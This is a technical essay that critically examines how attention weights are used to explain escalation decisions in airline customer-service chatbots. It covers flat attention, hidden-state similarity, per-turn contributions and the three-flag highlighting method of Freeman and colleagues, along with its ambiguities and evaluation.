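The weights can also be flat because the network can pick out what matters without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, tested this by training classifiers with the weights fixed at equal values. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, let the network learn its weights, then replaced them with equal ones. Both used bidirectional LSTM encoders with the same kind of scoring layer as the airline classifier. The table shows how many points each change took off the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

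| Task | Points lost with equal weights from the start | Points lost when equal weights replace learned ones |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital discharge summaries | 6.9 | all (F1 falls to 0) |
| Type of anaemia in discharge summaries | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Single sentences, positive or negative | 0.9 | 2.8 |
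| News articles, world or business | 0.4 | 2.3 |

For the baseball and hockey posts, a network trained with equal attention weights does almost as well as one that learned its weights. The equal-weight network's encoder can compensate by giving irrelevant words hidden states that hardly affect the label. Performance drops much more when a network has learned to use unequal weights and they are then made equal. The diabetes task is the exception in both columns, because very few words indicate the label and averaging over about 1,900 words dilutes their effect.

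Flat weights sometimes result from a training fault. Tutek and Šnajder also tried dot-product attention, which compares the hidden states with the query directly, and at first the weights always came out equal. The default method for setting the query's initial values caused this, probably by making them so small that the scores barely differed. Drawing the initial values from a standard normal distribution fixed it. A fault like this would flatten the weights in every chat, so it can't explain a classifier whose weights are flat in only a tenth of escalations.

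Longer inputs can also flatten the weights, although the airline chats are too short for this to matter much. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) measured a related effect in the language model GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace*. The attention could separate only about 6% of the tokens from the rest before it behaved as if the weights were uniform.

### Hidden states that are nearly alike

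The network computes each turn's score from its hidden state alone, so two turns with the same hidden state get the same score. Similar hidden states therefore tend to give flat weights. They also make the weights unimportant, because a weighted average of nearly identical vectors is nearly the same whatever the weights are.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity with a quantity called conicity. It is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all $m$ hidden states:

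$$\text{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_m) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. Mohankumar and colleagues found average conicity between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTM encoders, depending on the dataset. Vectors with random directions gave between 0.02 and 0.30. For film reviews, the values were 0.69 for the LSTM encoder and 0.08 for the random vectors.

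They then randomly reassigned the attention weights to different words and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On several datasets, the probabilities hardly changed. In those models, the classifier would give almost the same answer if the highest weight were moved to a different word.

To test whether similarity was the cause, Mohankumar and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder with more varied hidden states. One adds conicity to the training loss. The other removes from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. For film reviews, the first method cut conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights in the new models changed their outputs significantly.

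Similar hidden states also make it harder for the network to learn unequal weights. The mixture $v$ is the weighted sum of the hidden states, and its rate of change with the score of turn $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_i} = a_i\,(h_i - v)$$

If every hidden state is close to the mixture, changing a score has almost no effect on $v$ or on the label, so the gradients that could push the scores apart during training are small.

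We don't know how far this applies to the airline chats, because Freeman and colleagues don't report conicity and the published values come from encoders that read words rather than whole messages. Conicity also depends on length, much as $\alpha$ does. If $m$ hidden states of equal size are all at right angles, their conicity is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 0.02 for 1,900 words but 0.58 for three turns. The value for three turns would look high next to the published values even though the three hidden states have nothing in common. For short chats, the average cosine between pairs of turns would be easier to interpret, because it is 0 for hidden states at right angles, however many there are.

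The shuffling test is no use for a chat whose weights are already flat, since shuffling equal weights changes nothing. An operator could instead put all the weight on one turn at a time and compare the resulting labels. If the labels are all about the same, the choice of weights doesn't matter in that chat.

Flat attention also doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction is uncertain. Li and colleagues measured the entropy of a language model's attention and the entropy of its next-token prediction for 97,995 generated tokens, and found a correlation of only −0.19. A model can attend to many tokens and still be confident about the next one, and the airline classifier could likewise be confident about an escalation when its weights are flat.

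Flat attention weights tend to be less informative about which inputs matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compared the weights in text classifiers with how much information each hidden state holds about the output. The weights matched the importance of the inputs better when the attention scores were more diverse.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

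Turns with equal weights can still influence the label differently, because a turn's influence depends on both its weight and what its hidden state adds to the score for "escalate". Both can be calculated exactly from the last step of the network.

With two labels, the probability of "escalate" depends only on the difference between the two class scores. Let $w$ be the class vector for "escalate" minus the one for "carry on", and $b$ the corresponding difference between the constants. Since the mixture is a weighted sum, the difference in scores splits into one term per turn:

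$$s = w^{\top} v + b = \sum_i a_i\,(w^{\top} h_i) + b$$

The product $w^{\top} h_i$ is positive if the hidden state of turn $i$ favours escalation and negative if it favours carrying on. Multiplying it by the weight gives the turn's contribution. For example, with equal weights and $b = 0$:

| Turn | Weight | $w^{\top} h_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
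| 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.60 |

The total of 0.60 corresponds to a 65% probability of escalation. Shading the three turns by weight would give them all the same colour, whereas shading by contribution would highlight turn 1 and show that turn 2 counted against escalating.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, use the same split and call the product a polarity score. Their experiments show that a classifier can work well on polarity scores alone. They divided the attention scores by a constant before the softmax, so a very large constant makes the weights almost equal. In their simplest model, raising the constant from 10 to 10,000 left accuracy at about 89% on film reviews and 92.8% on newsgroup posts, but lowered it from 82.2% to 79.6% on single sentences. Words that appear mostly in positive texts had positive polarity scores, words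 that appear mostly in negative texts had negative ones, and the average was enough to classify most texts correctly.

Tutek and Šnajder add the constant $b$ to every turn's product, which they can do because the weights sum to 1. Each result is then the score the network would give if that turn had all the weight. In the example, turn 1 alone would give an 88% probability of escalation, turn 2 would give 38%, and turn 3 57%. This is the one-turn-at-a-time check for whether the weights matter, and it requires no further runs of the encoder.

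The split requires only the classifier's last run and one extra product per turn, so it adds almost no delay and doesn't need the attention history. It also works for classifiers with a causal encoder and a fixed query, where the history contains no information beyond its last row. McKenzie and colleagues' probes already have this form, with each token's value in place of $w^{\top} h_i$.

However, the contributions belong to hidden states, which mix in information from other turns. If the user writes "get me a human" in turn 3, the backward pass may carry some of its effect into turn 1's contribution. An agent who read only turn 1 would then find nothing that explains the escalation.

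Tutek and Šnajder found a lot of this mixing at the word level. In one sentence they plotted, most words on their own gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, even words with no bearing on the label. Across correctly classified news articles, the average word on its own gave the right label a probability of 0.89, where a neutral word should give about 0.5. For single sentences, the average was 0.71. When hidden states are this similar, the contributions are nearly as flat as the weights.

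They reduced the mixing by penalising the network during training for hidden states that moved far from the original word vectors. The average for the news articles fell from 0.89 to 0.62, while the F1 score fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. An operator who wants to shade turns by contribution could train the turn-level encoder similarly, keeping each hidden state close to its turn vector.

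## Three kinds of change and how they are scored

When the final attention is flat ($\alpha$ at or below 0.18), Freeman and colleagues look through the attention history for three kinds of change:

- In an attention dependency switch, a new turn takes the weights from flat to not flat, or back.
- In a context dependency switch, a new turn moves the attention score of an earlier turn by at least 0.095.
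- In a variation dependency switch, the score of one turn moves by at least 0.124 per step on average over the whole chat.

Each turn gets a flag of 1 or 0 for each of the three kinds of change. The mean of these flags, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, determines how darkly the turn is shaded.

### The attention flag

Write $a^{(t)}$ for the row of weights over the first $t$ turns. Turn $t$ gets the attention flag if its arrival takes $\alpha$ across the cut-off in either direction:

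$$\alpha(a^{(t-1)}) < 0.18 \le \alpha(a^{(t)}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha(a^{(t)}) < 0.18 \le \alpha(a^{(t-1)})$$

The first turn can never get this flag because it has no earlier row to compare with.

When the method applies, the number of attention flags is even, because the first and last rows are both flat. If one turn makes the weights uneven, a later turn must flatten them again, and both get the flag, so the attention flag alone never singles out one turn.

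A new turn can cause an attention switch without changing any earlier score, because dilution can move $\alpha$ across the cut-off. Freeman and colleagues show a chat in which the weights go from flat to uneven at turn 4, though no earlier turn changes much. They also show the opposite case, in which all the earlier turns change at turn 6 but the weights were already uneven and stay uneven.

### The context and variation flags

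A context switch involves two turns, an earlier turn $j$ whose score moves and a new turn $t$ that moves it:

$$\left| z_j^{(t)} - z_j^{(t-1)} \right| \ge 0.095, \qquad j < t$$

A variation switch involves only one turn. In a chat of $N$ turns, turn $i$ gets the variation flag if

$$\frac{1}{N-i} \sum_{t=i+1}^{N} \left| z_i^{(t)} - z_i^{(t-1)} \right| \ge 0.124$$

The sum has one term for each turn that arrived after turn $i$, and dividing by $N-i$ gives the average movement per step.

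Freeman and colleagues applied both formulas to the raw scores but printed them with their symbol for the attention weights. Only the attention flag uses weights. Implementing the formulas as printed would produce very different flags, because dilution alone can change a weight by more than five times the context cut-off.

The cut-offs for scores are low. If two turns have equal weights and the score of one rises by 0.095, the weights become 0.52 and 0.48, which would look the same on an agent's screen. The scores of two turns have to differ by about 0.91 before the turns stop counting as flat.

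Both cut-offs are 75th percentiles of the values that Freeman and colleagues measured, so about a quarter of the values pass. That would be true even if the classifier hardly re-encoded its turns, because the cut-offs would be lower too. Freeman and colleagues compared the flags with manual tagging of 100 randomly chosen chats. The manual tagging agreed with the context switches in all 100 chats and with the variation switches in 99. This supports using the cut-offs to find noticeable movement, but doesn't test whether the movement affected the decision to escalate.

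The cut-off for an average is higher than the cut-off for a single change, probably because the chats vary in length. The longest chat in the data has 43 turns, which gives 903 single changes but only 42 averages, while a three-turn chat gives three single changes and two averages. Long chats therefore make up a much larger share of the single changes than of the averages, and many of their changes happen long after the turn arrived, when scores probably move less.

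### A worked example

Take a three-turn chat with these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Prefix | Score of turn 1 | Score of turn 2 | Score of turn 3 | Weights | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0 | | | 1.00 | 0 |
| Turns 1–2 | 1.0 | 0 | | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Turns 1–3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.34, 0.31, 0.34 | 0.003 |

The last row is flat, so the method applies.

$\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.21 at turn 2 and falls to 0.003 at turn 3. Both changes cross the cut-off of 0.18, so both turns get the attention flag.

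Turn 1's value changes by 1.0 when turn 2 arrives and by 0.9 when turn 3 arrives. The average change is 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.124, so turn 1 gets the variation flag. Turn 2 has one later step and its value doesn't change, so it doesn't get the flag. Turn 3 has no later steps, so the formula divides zero by zero. For now, this example treats that result as no flag.

There are two context switches. Turn 2 moves turn 1 by 1.0, and turn 3 moves turn 1 by 0.9. Turn 3 doesn't move turn 2. Each switch involves two turns, and the printed rules don't specify which one gets the flag. Flagging the turn that moved would flag only turn 1, while flagging the turn that arrived would flag turns 2 and 3.

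| Turn | Attention | Variation | Context, if the moved turn gets it | Value | Context, if the new turn gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The ranking reverses. An agent would see turn 1 as the darkest message under one reading and the lightest under the other.

### Which turn gets the context flag

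Neither the paper nor the patent mentions this ambiguity, and their wording supports both readings. Freeman and colleagues define a context change as one "in" the earlier turn "by addition of" the new one, which suggests that the flag belongs to the earlier turn. Beaver and colleagues use nearly the same definition in a continuation of the patent, granted in July 2023. But they also describe a version that gives each combination of flags its own colour, and write that the reader can deduce the events that a turn "must have triggered". This suggests that the flag belongs to the new turn, since a turn triggers a context switch when it is added.

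The patent's example of the coloured version helps to decide between the readings, because it shows which flags each turn has instead of only their mean. Decoded, it looks like this:

| Turn | Message | Attention | Context | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I change my ticket? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | bwrlzd | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | How do I change my ticket? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | I would like to change my destination airport | 0 | 1 | 0 |
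| 5 | Same day flight changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(The patent's colour formula and colour legend contradict each other on turns 1 and 3. The formula makes a turn white if it has all three flags and black if it has none, and the legend has these the other way round. The table follows the legend, since turn 1 is white and a first turn can't have the attention flag.)

Turns 2 and 5 have the variation flag but not the context flag. That can't happen if the context flag goes to the turn that moved, because an average movement of at least 0.124 requires at least one step that large, which would also pass the context cut-off of 0.095. There is no conflict if the flag goes to the new turn. Turn 2, for example, didn't move turn 1 much when it arrived, but later turns moved turn 2.

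So the software behind this example probably gave the context flag to the new turn. This conclusion depends on the patent's example using the paper's cut-offs, or at least a variation cut-off no lower than the context cut-off. The patent gives no numbers for either cut-off.

The choice also determines how much new information the context flag adds. If the flag goes to the moved turn, every turn with the variation flag also has the context flag, so one large change in a turn's score counts twice in the mean. If it goes to the new turn, the context flag describes how that turn affects others, while the variation flag describes how others affect it. A value of 2/3 could then have two quite different causes, and both would appear as the same shade.

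Some chats get no useful shading if the new turn gets the context flag. Suppose a chat has two turns, both rows are flat, and turn 2 changed the score of turn 1 by 0.5. Neither turn gets the attention flag. Turn 1 gets the variation flag and turn 2 gets the context flag, so both have the value 1/3 and the same shade. If turn 1 got the context flag instead, its value would be 2/3 and turn 2's would be 0.

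### Early and late turns have different chances

A turn's position limits the value it can reach. If the undefined variation flag of the last turn counts as 0, the highest possible values are:

| Position in the chat | If the moved turn gets the context flag | If the new turn gets it |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Turns in between | 1 | 1 |
| Last turn | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If a user types "get me a human" and the chat escalates at once, that message is the last turn and can't have the darkest shade under either reading.

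A turn's position also affects how many chances it has to be flagged. In a six-turn chat, five later turns can move turn 1, and none can move turn 6. If each of these changes had an independent one-in-four chance of passing the cut-off, turn 1 would get the context flag 76% of the time under the moved-turn reading, and turn 6 never would. Under the new-turn reading, these figures would be reversed, because turn 6 can move five earlier turns and turn 1 can't move any. The changes aren't independent, so 76% is only a rough guide. But a 75th-percentile cut-off can still flag far more than a quarter of the turns, and it flags some positions much more often than others.

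The variation flag has a bias of its own, because it averages over a different number of steps for each turn. In the experiments by Madureira and colleagues, the hidden state of a word moved most when the next word arrived and much less afterwards. Suppose scores in a five-turn chat behave similarly, so that each turn moves by 0.30 when the next turn arrives and by 0.05 at each step after that. The averages are then:

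| Turn | Later steps | Average movement | Variation flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

All four turns follow the same pattern, and turn 1 goes unflagged only because it has been in the chat longest. An operator could reduce this bias by comparing each turn's movement with the usual movement of turns that have been in the chat for the same number of steps.

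### The variation flag of the last turn

The variation formula is undefined for the last turn, where $i = N$, because it divides an empty sum by zero. The patent prints the same formula, and neither document gives a separate rule for this case. Yet Freeman and colleagues print a five-turn chat about a refund in which the last message, "check refund status", has the value 1, which requires all three flags, including variation. The last turn in the patent's coloured example also has the variation flag.

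One possible explanation is that the software counted the undefined result as a yes. Another chat in the paper, with seven turns about a refund for a ticket bought through Expedia, makes it unlikely that it always did so. Turn 6 has the value 1 and turn 7 has 1/3. The variation flag of turn 6 depends only on the arrival of turn 7, so turn 7 must have moved turn 6 by at least 0.124. If new turns get the context flag, turn 7 has it for moving turn 6. That flag accounts for the full 1/3, so turn 7 can't also have the variation flag.

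The five-turn examples may instead be the beginnings of longer chats. The patent prints only the first five turns of the Expedia chat, ending on a turn with the value 1, and the values match those in the paper's seven-turn version apart from rounding. If the other two examples are also cut short, the formula works for their final messages because more turns followed. Either way, anyone who implements the method has to choose a rule for the last turn, because a live chat has no later turns at the moment of escalation.

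### What yes/no flags leave out

The context and variation flags measure the size of a change but not its direction, so a rise and a fall count the same. In the worked example, turn 1 first gains attention and then loses nearly all of it. An agent who saw turn 1 in the darkest shade couldn't tell whether the classifier had started or stopped relying on the message. Similarly, the attention flag gives the same mark to a turn that ends flatness and a turn that restores it.

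The flags also lose information about the size and timing of changes. The next table shows possible scores for turn 1 over the five prefixes of a five-turn chat. The context column shows whether any single step passes the cut-off, no matter which turn gets the flag.

| Scores of turn 1 | Change from first to last | Largest step | Average step | Context switch | Variation switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
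| 0, 0.09, 0.18, 0.27, 0.36 | +0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 0, 0.13, 0, 0.13, 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | yes | yes |
| 0, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4.00 | +4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |

A steady rise to 0.36 passes neither cut-off, while a score that moves back and forth and ends where it began passes both. The third and fourth rows have the same results, although a jump at the stopping point is more likely to be related to the escalation than a jump at turn 2. A jump of 4.00 gets the same result as the small back-and-forth movement.

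Medical statisticians have long warned against this kind of cut-off. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* argues that someone just below a cut-off is rarely completely different from someone just above it. It cites a calculation by Ensor and colleagues that splitting body mass index into two groups in trials of exercise in pregnancy lost as much information as throwing away about a third of the data. By the same logic, a score that moves by 0.094 shouldn't count as still if one that moves by 0.096 counts as changed.

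According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, splitting data at a percentile fixed in advance doesn't introduce bias, although using two categories loses more information than using any larger number. Bias comes from trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the best result. Freeman and colleagues tried several values for the attention cut-off, but judged them by whether the weights looked flat to people. They don't report adjusting the other two cut-offs to make the highlighted messages look right.

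A study of changes in mood and self-esteem shows what a yes/no measure can miss. *Self-esteem instability and affective instability in everyday life after remission* (Santangelo, Kockler and colleagues, 2020) compared 60 women with borderline personality disorder with 35 who no longer met the criteria for it. They rated their self-esteem 12 times a day for four days. The study scored the changes between consecutive ratings in three ways. Squaring each difference gave more weight to large changes, a yes/no measure picked out the largest 10% of changes, and a third analysis treated rises and falls separately.

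On the yes/no measure, the odds of a large change in self-esteem were about 2.5 times as high in the group with the disorder. That measure ignores direction, but the separate analysis of rises and falls showed that this group had larger falls, while the rises didn't differ significantly. From a high starting point, the group's self-esteem fell by an average of 2.99 points on a scale of 0 to 9, compared with 1.50 in the group in remission. The same three measurements would work on an attention history, and the third would distinguish a turn that gained attention from one that lost it.

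Categories are easier to communicate than continuous values but lose information, according to *Non-linear relationships in clinical research*. An agent with a few seconds to read a chat may be better off with four shades than with a precise number beside every message. But the operator could measure the movement on a continuous scale and then divide it into four shades, with the darkest for the largest movements. Freeman and colleagues' method makes the yes/no decisions first, so even a very large movement adds only 1/3 per flag.

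Freeman and colleagues suggest considering more kinds of change in future work, which would allow more shades. With six flags instead of three, a turn could have seven values instead of four. This would break some ties, but each flag would still not record the size of the change it detects. Keeping the measured values would preserve that size without adding new kinds of change. In the worked example, the average movements are 0.95 for turn 1 and 0 for turn 2. Only turn 3 would need a separate rule, because it has no history yet.

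## What the airline chat study found

Freeman and colleagues tried the method on 7,754 chats with two airlines' assistants, 20,808 turns in all. Of these chats, 1,268 are tagged for escalation.

The two assistants attract different kinds of chats. One airline supplied 2,998 chats with 3 to 43 turns each and an average of 4.7. The other supplied 4,756, but most of its users ask a single question such as "baggage policy" and leave, so the median chat has one turn and no history to examine. Most of the evidence on changing attention therefore comes from one airline. (The paper gives an overall average of 3.38 turns per chat, but its own totals work out at 2.68, so the overall median of 3 printed beside it may be too high as well.)

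Averaged over five random splits, the classifier had a precision of 87.7%, a recall of 75.9% and an F1 score of 81.3%. About one in eight of its escalations was unnecessary, and it missed about one in four of the chats that should have been escalated. These scores are for whole chats, and a chat counts as an escalation if any of its turns has that label. A classifier that escalates the right chat at the wrong turn would therefore get full credit, even though the turn it chooses determines which attention weights the agent sees and whether they are flat.

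### Which changes coincide with escalation

Freeman and colleagues left out the single-turn chats, then counted how often each kind of change happened and how often it coincided with an escalation.

| Change | Total | Coincided with escalation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (a new turn moves an earlier turn's score) | 4,563 | 766 | 17% |
| Variation (a turn's score moves a lot on average) | 2,536 | 1,098 | 43% |
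| Attention, from flat to not flat | 1,589 | 710 | 45% |
| Attention, from not flat to flat | 259 | 22 | 8% |

The airline chat study concluded that context switches had a "quite low" effect and that variation switches looked more useful. But the shading gives all three flags the same weight.

It isn't fully clear what the numbers count. The context total is a number of turns, but the 766 cases in which a change coincided "at least once" with escalation could be chats. A variation switch describes a turn over the whole chat, so it has no single moment that could coincide with escalation. The variation total of 2,536 is also lower than expected. Of the 20,808 turns, 13,054 are followed by another turn (all but the last in each chat). If the cut-off is the 75th percentile of their movements, about 3,260 should pass. Either the cut-off or the count probably covers only part of the data.

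With that caution, we can compare the shares with chance. There are 13,054 turns after the first turn of a chat. If each tagged chat escalates once, at most 1,268 of them were escalations, or just under 10%. A change unrelated to escalation would coincide with it about that often. The switch from flat to not flat coincides with escalation 45% of the time, so the two do seem to be related. The switch back to flat is close to the chance level.

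Some of the 1,589 switches out of flatness are automatic. The first row always counts as flat, so any chat whose second row is uneven has a switch at turn 2. If the chat also escalates at turn 2, it adds one to the 710.

A bigger problem with using the 710 cases as evidence for the highlighting is that none of them needs the new method. When the weights go from flat to uneven at the stopping point, the final attention is uneven, so the agent gets the ordinary shading. Only the 22 cases in the last row of the table are chats whose attention becomes flat at the moment of escalation.

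By comparison, 138 escalated chats ended with flat weights, so in at least 116 of them the weights were already flat one turn earlier or there was no earlier turn. At most 16% therefore follow the pattern of the chat that begins "Hi. I need help.", which the paper uses to motivate the method. Some of the others may have had uneven weights further back. The rest were flat throughout, so none of their turns can have the attention flag, and their shading depends entirely on score changes that never made the weights count as uneven.

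### Flat attention may be the normal state

Freeman and colleagues don't calculate how many chats ended uneven, but the number follows from their published totals. Every chat starts flat, so a chat that ends uneven has one more switch out of flatness than into it, and a chat that ends flat has equal numbers of both. Subtracting the 259 switches into flatness from the 1,589 out of it therefore gives 1,330 chats that ended uneven.

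Of the 1,268 escalated chats, 1,130 ended uneven. If the counts cover the whole dataset and the escalated chats stop where they escalate, only about 200 of the other chats ended uneven. At least 2,919 of the other chats had more than one turn, since every chat from the first airline did, as did at least a quarter of those from the second. So at most 7% of the other chats with more than one turn ended uneven, compared with 89% of the escalated chats.

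If this is right, the classifier's attention is usually flat and becomes concentrated mainly in chats that are heading for escalation. Escalated chats with flat attention would then resemble chats that should carry on, and the classifier should get more of them wrong. It does seem to do worse on them. Freeman and colleagues dropped 53 of the 138 escalated chats with flat attention because the classifier had misclassified them, so it caught only 62% of these escalations, compared with 76% in the accuracy test. In a live system, the classifier would never have transferred most of those 53 chats to an agent.

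### Uneven shading is easy to produce

One of the paper's main results is that the new shading is hardly ever flat. At a cut-off of 0.5, 20% of chats are flat when shaded by attention weights, and none are flat after the new shading replaces the weights in those chats.

This doesn't show that the shading is right, because $\alpha$ doesn't depend on which turn has which share. For example, if the turns in a five-turn chat about a refund have the values 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375, and $\alpha$ is about 1.49, well above the cut-off. Shuffling the five shades among the turns at random would leave $\alpha$ unchanged.

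### The reviewers' ratings

Freeman and colleagues tested whether the shading marked the right turns by having three reviewers, none of whom had used the assistant before, rate it in the 85 flat chats that the classifier had labelled correctly. The reviewers were told that darker turns supposedly had more influence on the escalation, and were asked how far they agreed with the shading, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (perfect agreement). The average rating was 6, which Freeman and colleagues describe as adequate.

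A rating of 6 is hard to interpret without another rating to compare it with. Freeman and colleagues did not directly compare their method with ordinary attention shading over the whole dataset, because their method is only for flat cases. They could still have asked the reviewers to rate the same 85 chats with the shades shuffled, or with the latest turns darkest.

The paper's own examples suggest that the latest turns would be a serious competitor. The refund chat with the values above got a 9 and two 10s:

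| Turn | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A question about where to check on a refund | 0 |
| 2 | check refund status | 1/3 |
| 3 | refund processing times | 1/3 |
| 4 | check refund status | 1 |
| 5 | check refund status | 1 |

The two darkest messages are the last two, and both repeat turn 2. A rule that shaded the last two turns, or one that looked for repeated messages, would have produced nearly the same picture without using attention. In the six-turn reservation chat, the darkest message is turn 4, "whats the status of reservation # ggkk98". A rule based on recency wouldn't pick it out, but a reader might well choose it because it is the most complete request in the chat.

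The reviewers also saw the shading before giving their own view. Someone who sees a darkly shaded message and knows that the chat escalated can often think of a reason the message mattered. If the reviewers had first marked the turns they held responsible, Freeman and colleagues could have compared those marks with the shading. That comparison would show whether the shading is plausible to people, but not whether it is faithful to the classifier. To test faithfulness, they could have removed one turn at a time and run the classifier again. The extra computing time would not be a problem in an offline test of 85 chats.

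The study doesn't report how much the reviewers agreed with each other, so an average of 6 could come from three sixes or from a 2, a 6 and a 10. *Automated Conversation Review to Surface Virtual Assistant Misunderstandings* (Beaver and Mueen, 2020), by two of the same researchers, does report agreement for a related task. Three people voted on whether an assistant had understood each message, with "not sure" as a third option. They reached a clear majority on 87% of the messages to a train company's assistant, 77% for an airline and 72% for a telecommunications company. Almost a quarter of the airline messages therefore had no clear verdict, even on a nearly yes/no question, and judging how much each turn influenced an escalation is probably harder.

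The rated chats also seem to include ones from the classifier's training data. Freeman and colleagues drew the flat cases from 1,268 escalated chats, which matches the combined total in the training set (1,027) and test set (241) for the highlighting experiments. If the flat chats were split between the two sets in proportion to their sizes, only about 16 of the 85 came from the test set. An agent sees only new chats, on which attention may behave differently.

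The claim about speed has better support. Computing the shading took an average of 0.9 milliseconds per chat on a laptop, so the user wouldn't notice any delay. Beaver and colleagues write in the patent that the shading may shorten the agent's review and the user's wait, but neither document reports measurements of these times.

### The word "live"

Freeman and colleagues suggest a second use for the shading, which is to help developers find mistakes in the classifier. Their example is a chat about taking a pet on a flight:

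| Turn | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | petsafe | 0 |
| 2 | contact live animal desk | 2/3 |
| 3 | petsafe | 2/3 |
| 4 | pit bull kennels # ggkk98 | 1/3 |
| 5 | kennel requirements | 1/3 |
| 6 | live animal embargos | 2/3 |
| 7 | purchasing an in-cabin kennel | 1/3 |

Users who want a human often ask for a "live customer representative", so the word "live" is a sign that a chat should escalate. In this chat, it refers to animals. Freeman and colleagues think that turn 6 is dark because the classifier reacted to the word regardless of its meaning. They suggest giving the classifier sequences of several words as input so that it could tell the two uses apart. The final attention was flat in this chat, so a developer could not have spotted the problem from it.

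The shading isn't specific to the word "live", though the guess is a sensible one for this kind of classifier. Turn 3 contains only "petsafe", yet it is as dark as the two messages with "live". The identical message in turn 1 has no shade, perhaps partly because a first turn can't get the attention flag. Turn 2 has another possible explanation, since a user who types "contact live animal desk" may really want to talk to someone.

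A developer could check the guess by deleting "live" from turns 2 and 6 and running the classifier again. If the probability of escalation fell sharply, that would show the word had been raising it. Freeman and colleagues don't report doing this. The example shows that the shading can give a developer something useful to test. This is a more modest use than explaining an escalation to an agent, and a wrong hint does little harm.

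### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the study or a use of its three switches in another field. Freeman and colleagues proposed trying the method on fraud detection, anomaly detection and medical data.

Suitable systems exist in medicine. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) reviews ways of explaining models that work on text, time series and other ordered data, and describes attention as perhaps the most widespread in recent years. One of its examples is a system that predicts deaths in intensive care in real time and maps attention scores back to each measurement. Such a system could produce an attention history as new measurements arrive. But the review's sections on attention cover only the weights themselves and don't mention the airline study.

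Katrompas and Metsis (2023), in *Temporal Attention Signatures for Interpretable Time-Series Prediction*, studied a related problem using data on heartbeats, falls, weather, air quality and oxygen in lakes. They rescaled the final attention for each sequence and averaged it over all sequences with the same label. For falls, the average was high just before and during the fall, while for other movements it was spread over most of the sequence. This method doesn't use how attention changed as the sequence grew, and averaging by position suits sequences of fixed length better than chats, where the content of the third turn can vary widely.

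They also ran a check that would have been useful in the airline study, training 20 models on each dataset and comparing the resulting patterns. The patterns differed on average by 6% to 16% of the largest possible distance. These figures somewhat understate the variation, because the researchers kept only models that were accurate and ranked the time steps consistently. Nobody has reported whether a retrained airline classifier would flag the same turns. Freeman and colleagues themselves point out that a small change in training can greatly affect what a network learns.

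Beaver and Mueen's system, called Trace, looks for turns in which an assistant has misunderstood the user. By 2020 it had been in use for over three years, and the company was running it on more than 40 assistants. Trace includes the researchers' earlier algorithm for deciding when to escalate a chat, but it finds misunderstood turns by signs that a person can read directly, such as a user rewording a question, getting the same answer twice or swearing in the next message. It doesn't use attention weights to find them. On the telecommunications assistant, 28% of the turns that Trace ranked in the riskiest 5% were real misunderstandings, compared with the 14% expected in a random sample.

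## Turning an attention history into a picture

When a chat is escalated, the agent has a few seconds to look at it. The operator's triangular table of attention weights contains 15 weights even for a five-turn chat, so a display that fits beside the messages has to leave most of them out.

### One colour or three

Freeman and colleagues use four shades of blue, one step darker for each flag. The agent can compare two messages at a glance and only has to know that darker means more flags. But the agent can't tell from the shade which flags a message has.

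One version in the patent by Beaver and colleagues distinguishes the flags by colour. Each flag turns on one of a screen's three primary colours: red for an attention switch, green for a variation switch and blue for a context switch. The table shows the colours for one or two flags and their brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), calculated with the standard formula for screens.

| Flags | Colour | Brightness |
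|---|---|---|
| Context | Dark blue | 0.07 |
| Attention | Red | 0.21 |
| Attention and context | Pink | 0.28 |
| Variation | Green | 0.72 |
| Variation and context | Light blue | 0.79 |
| Attention and variation | Yellow | 0.93 |

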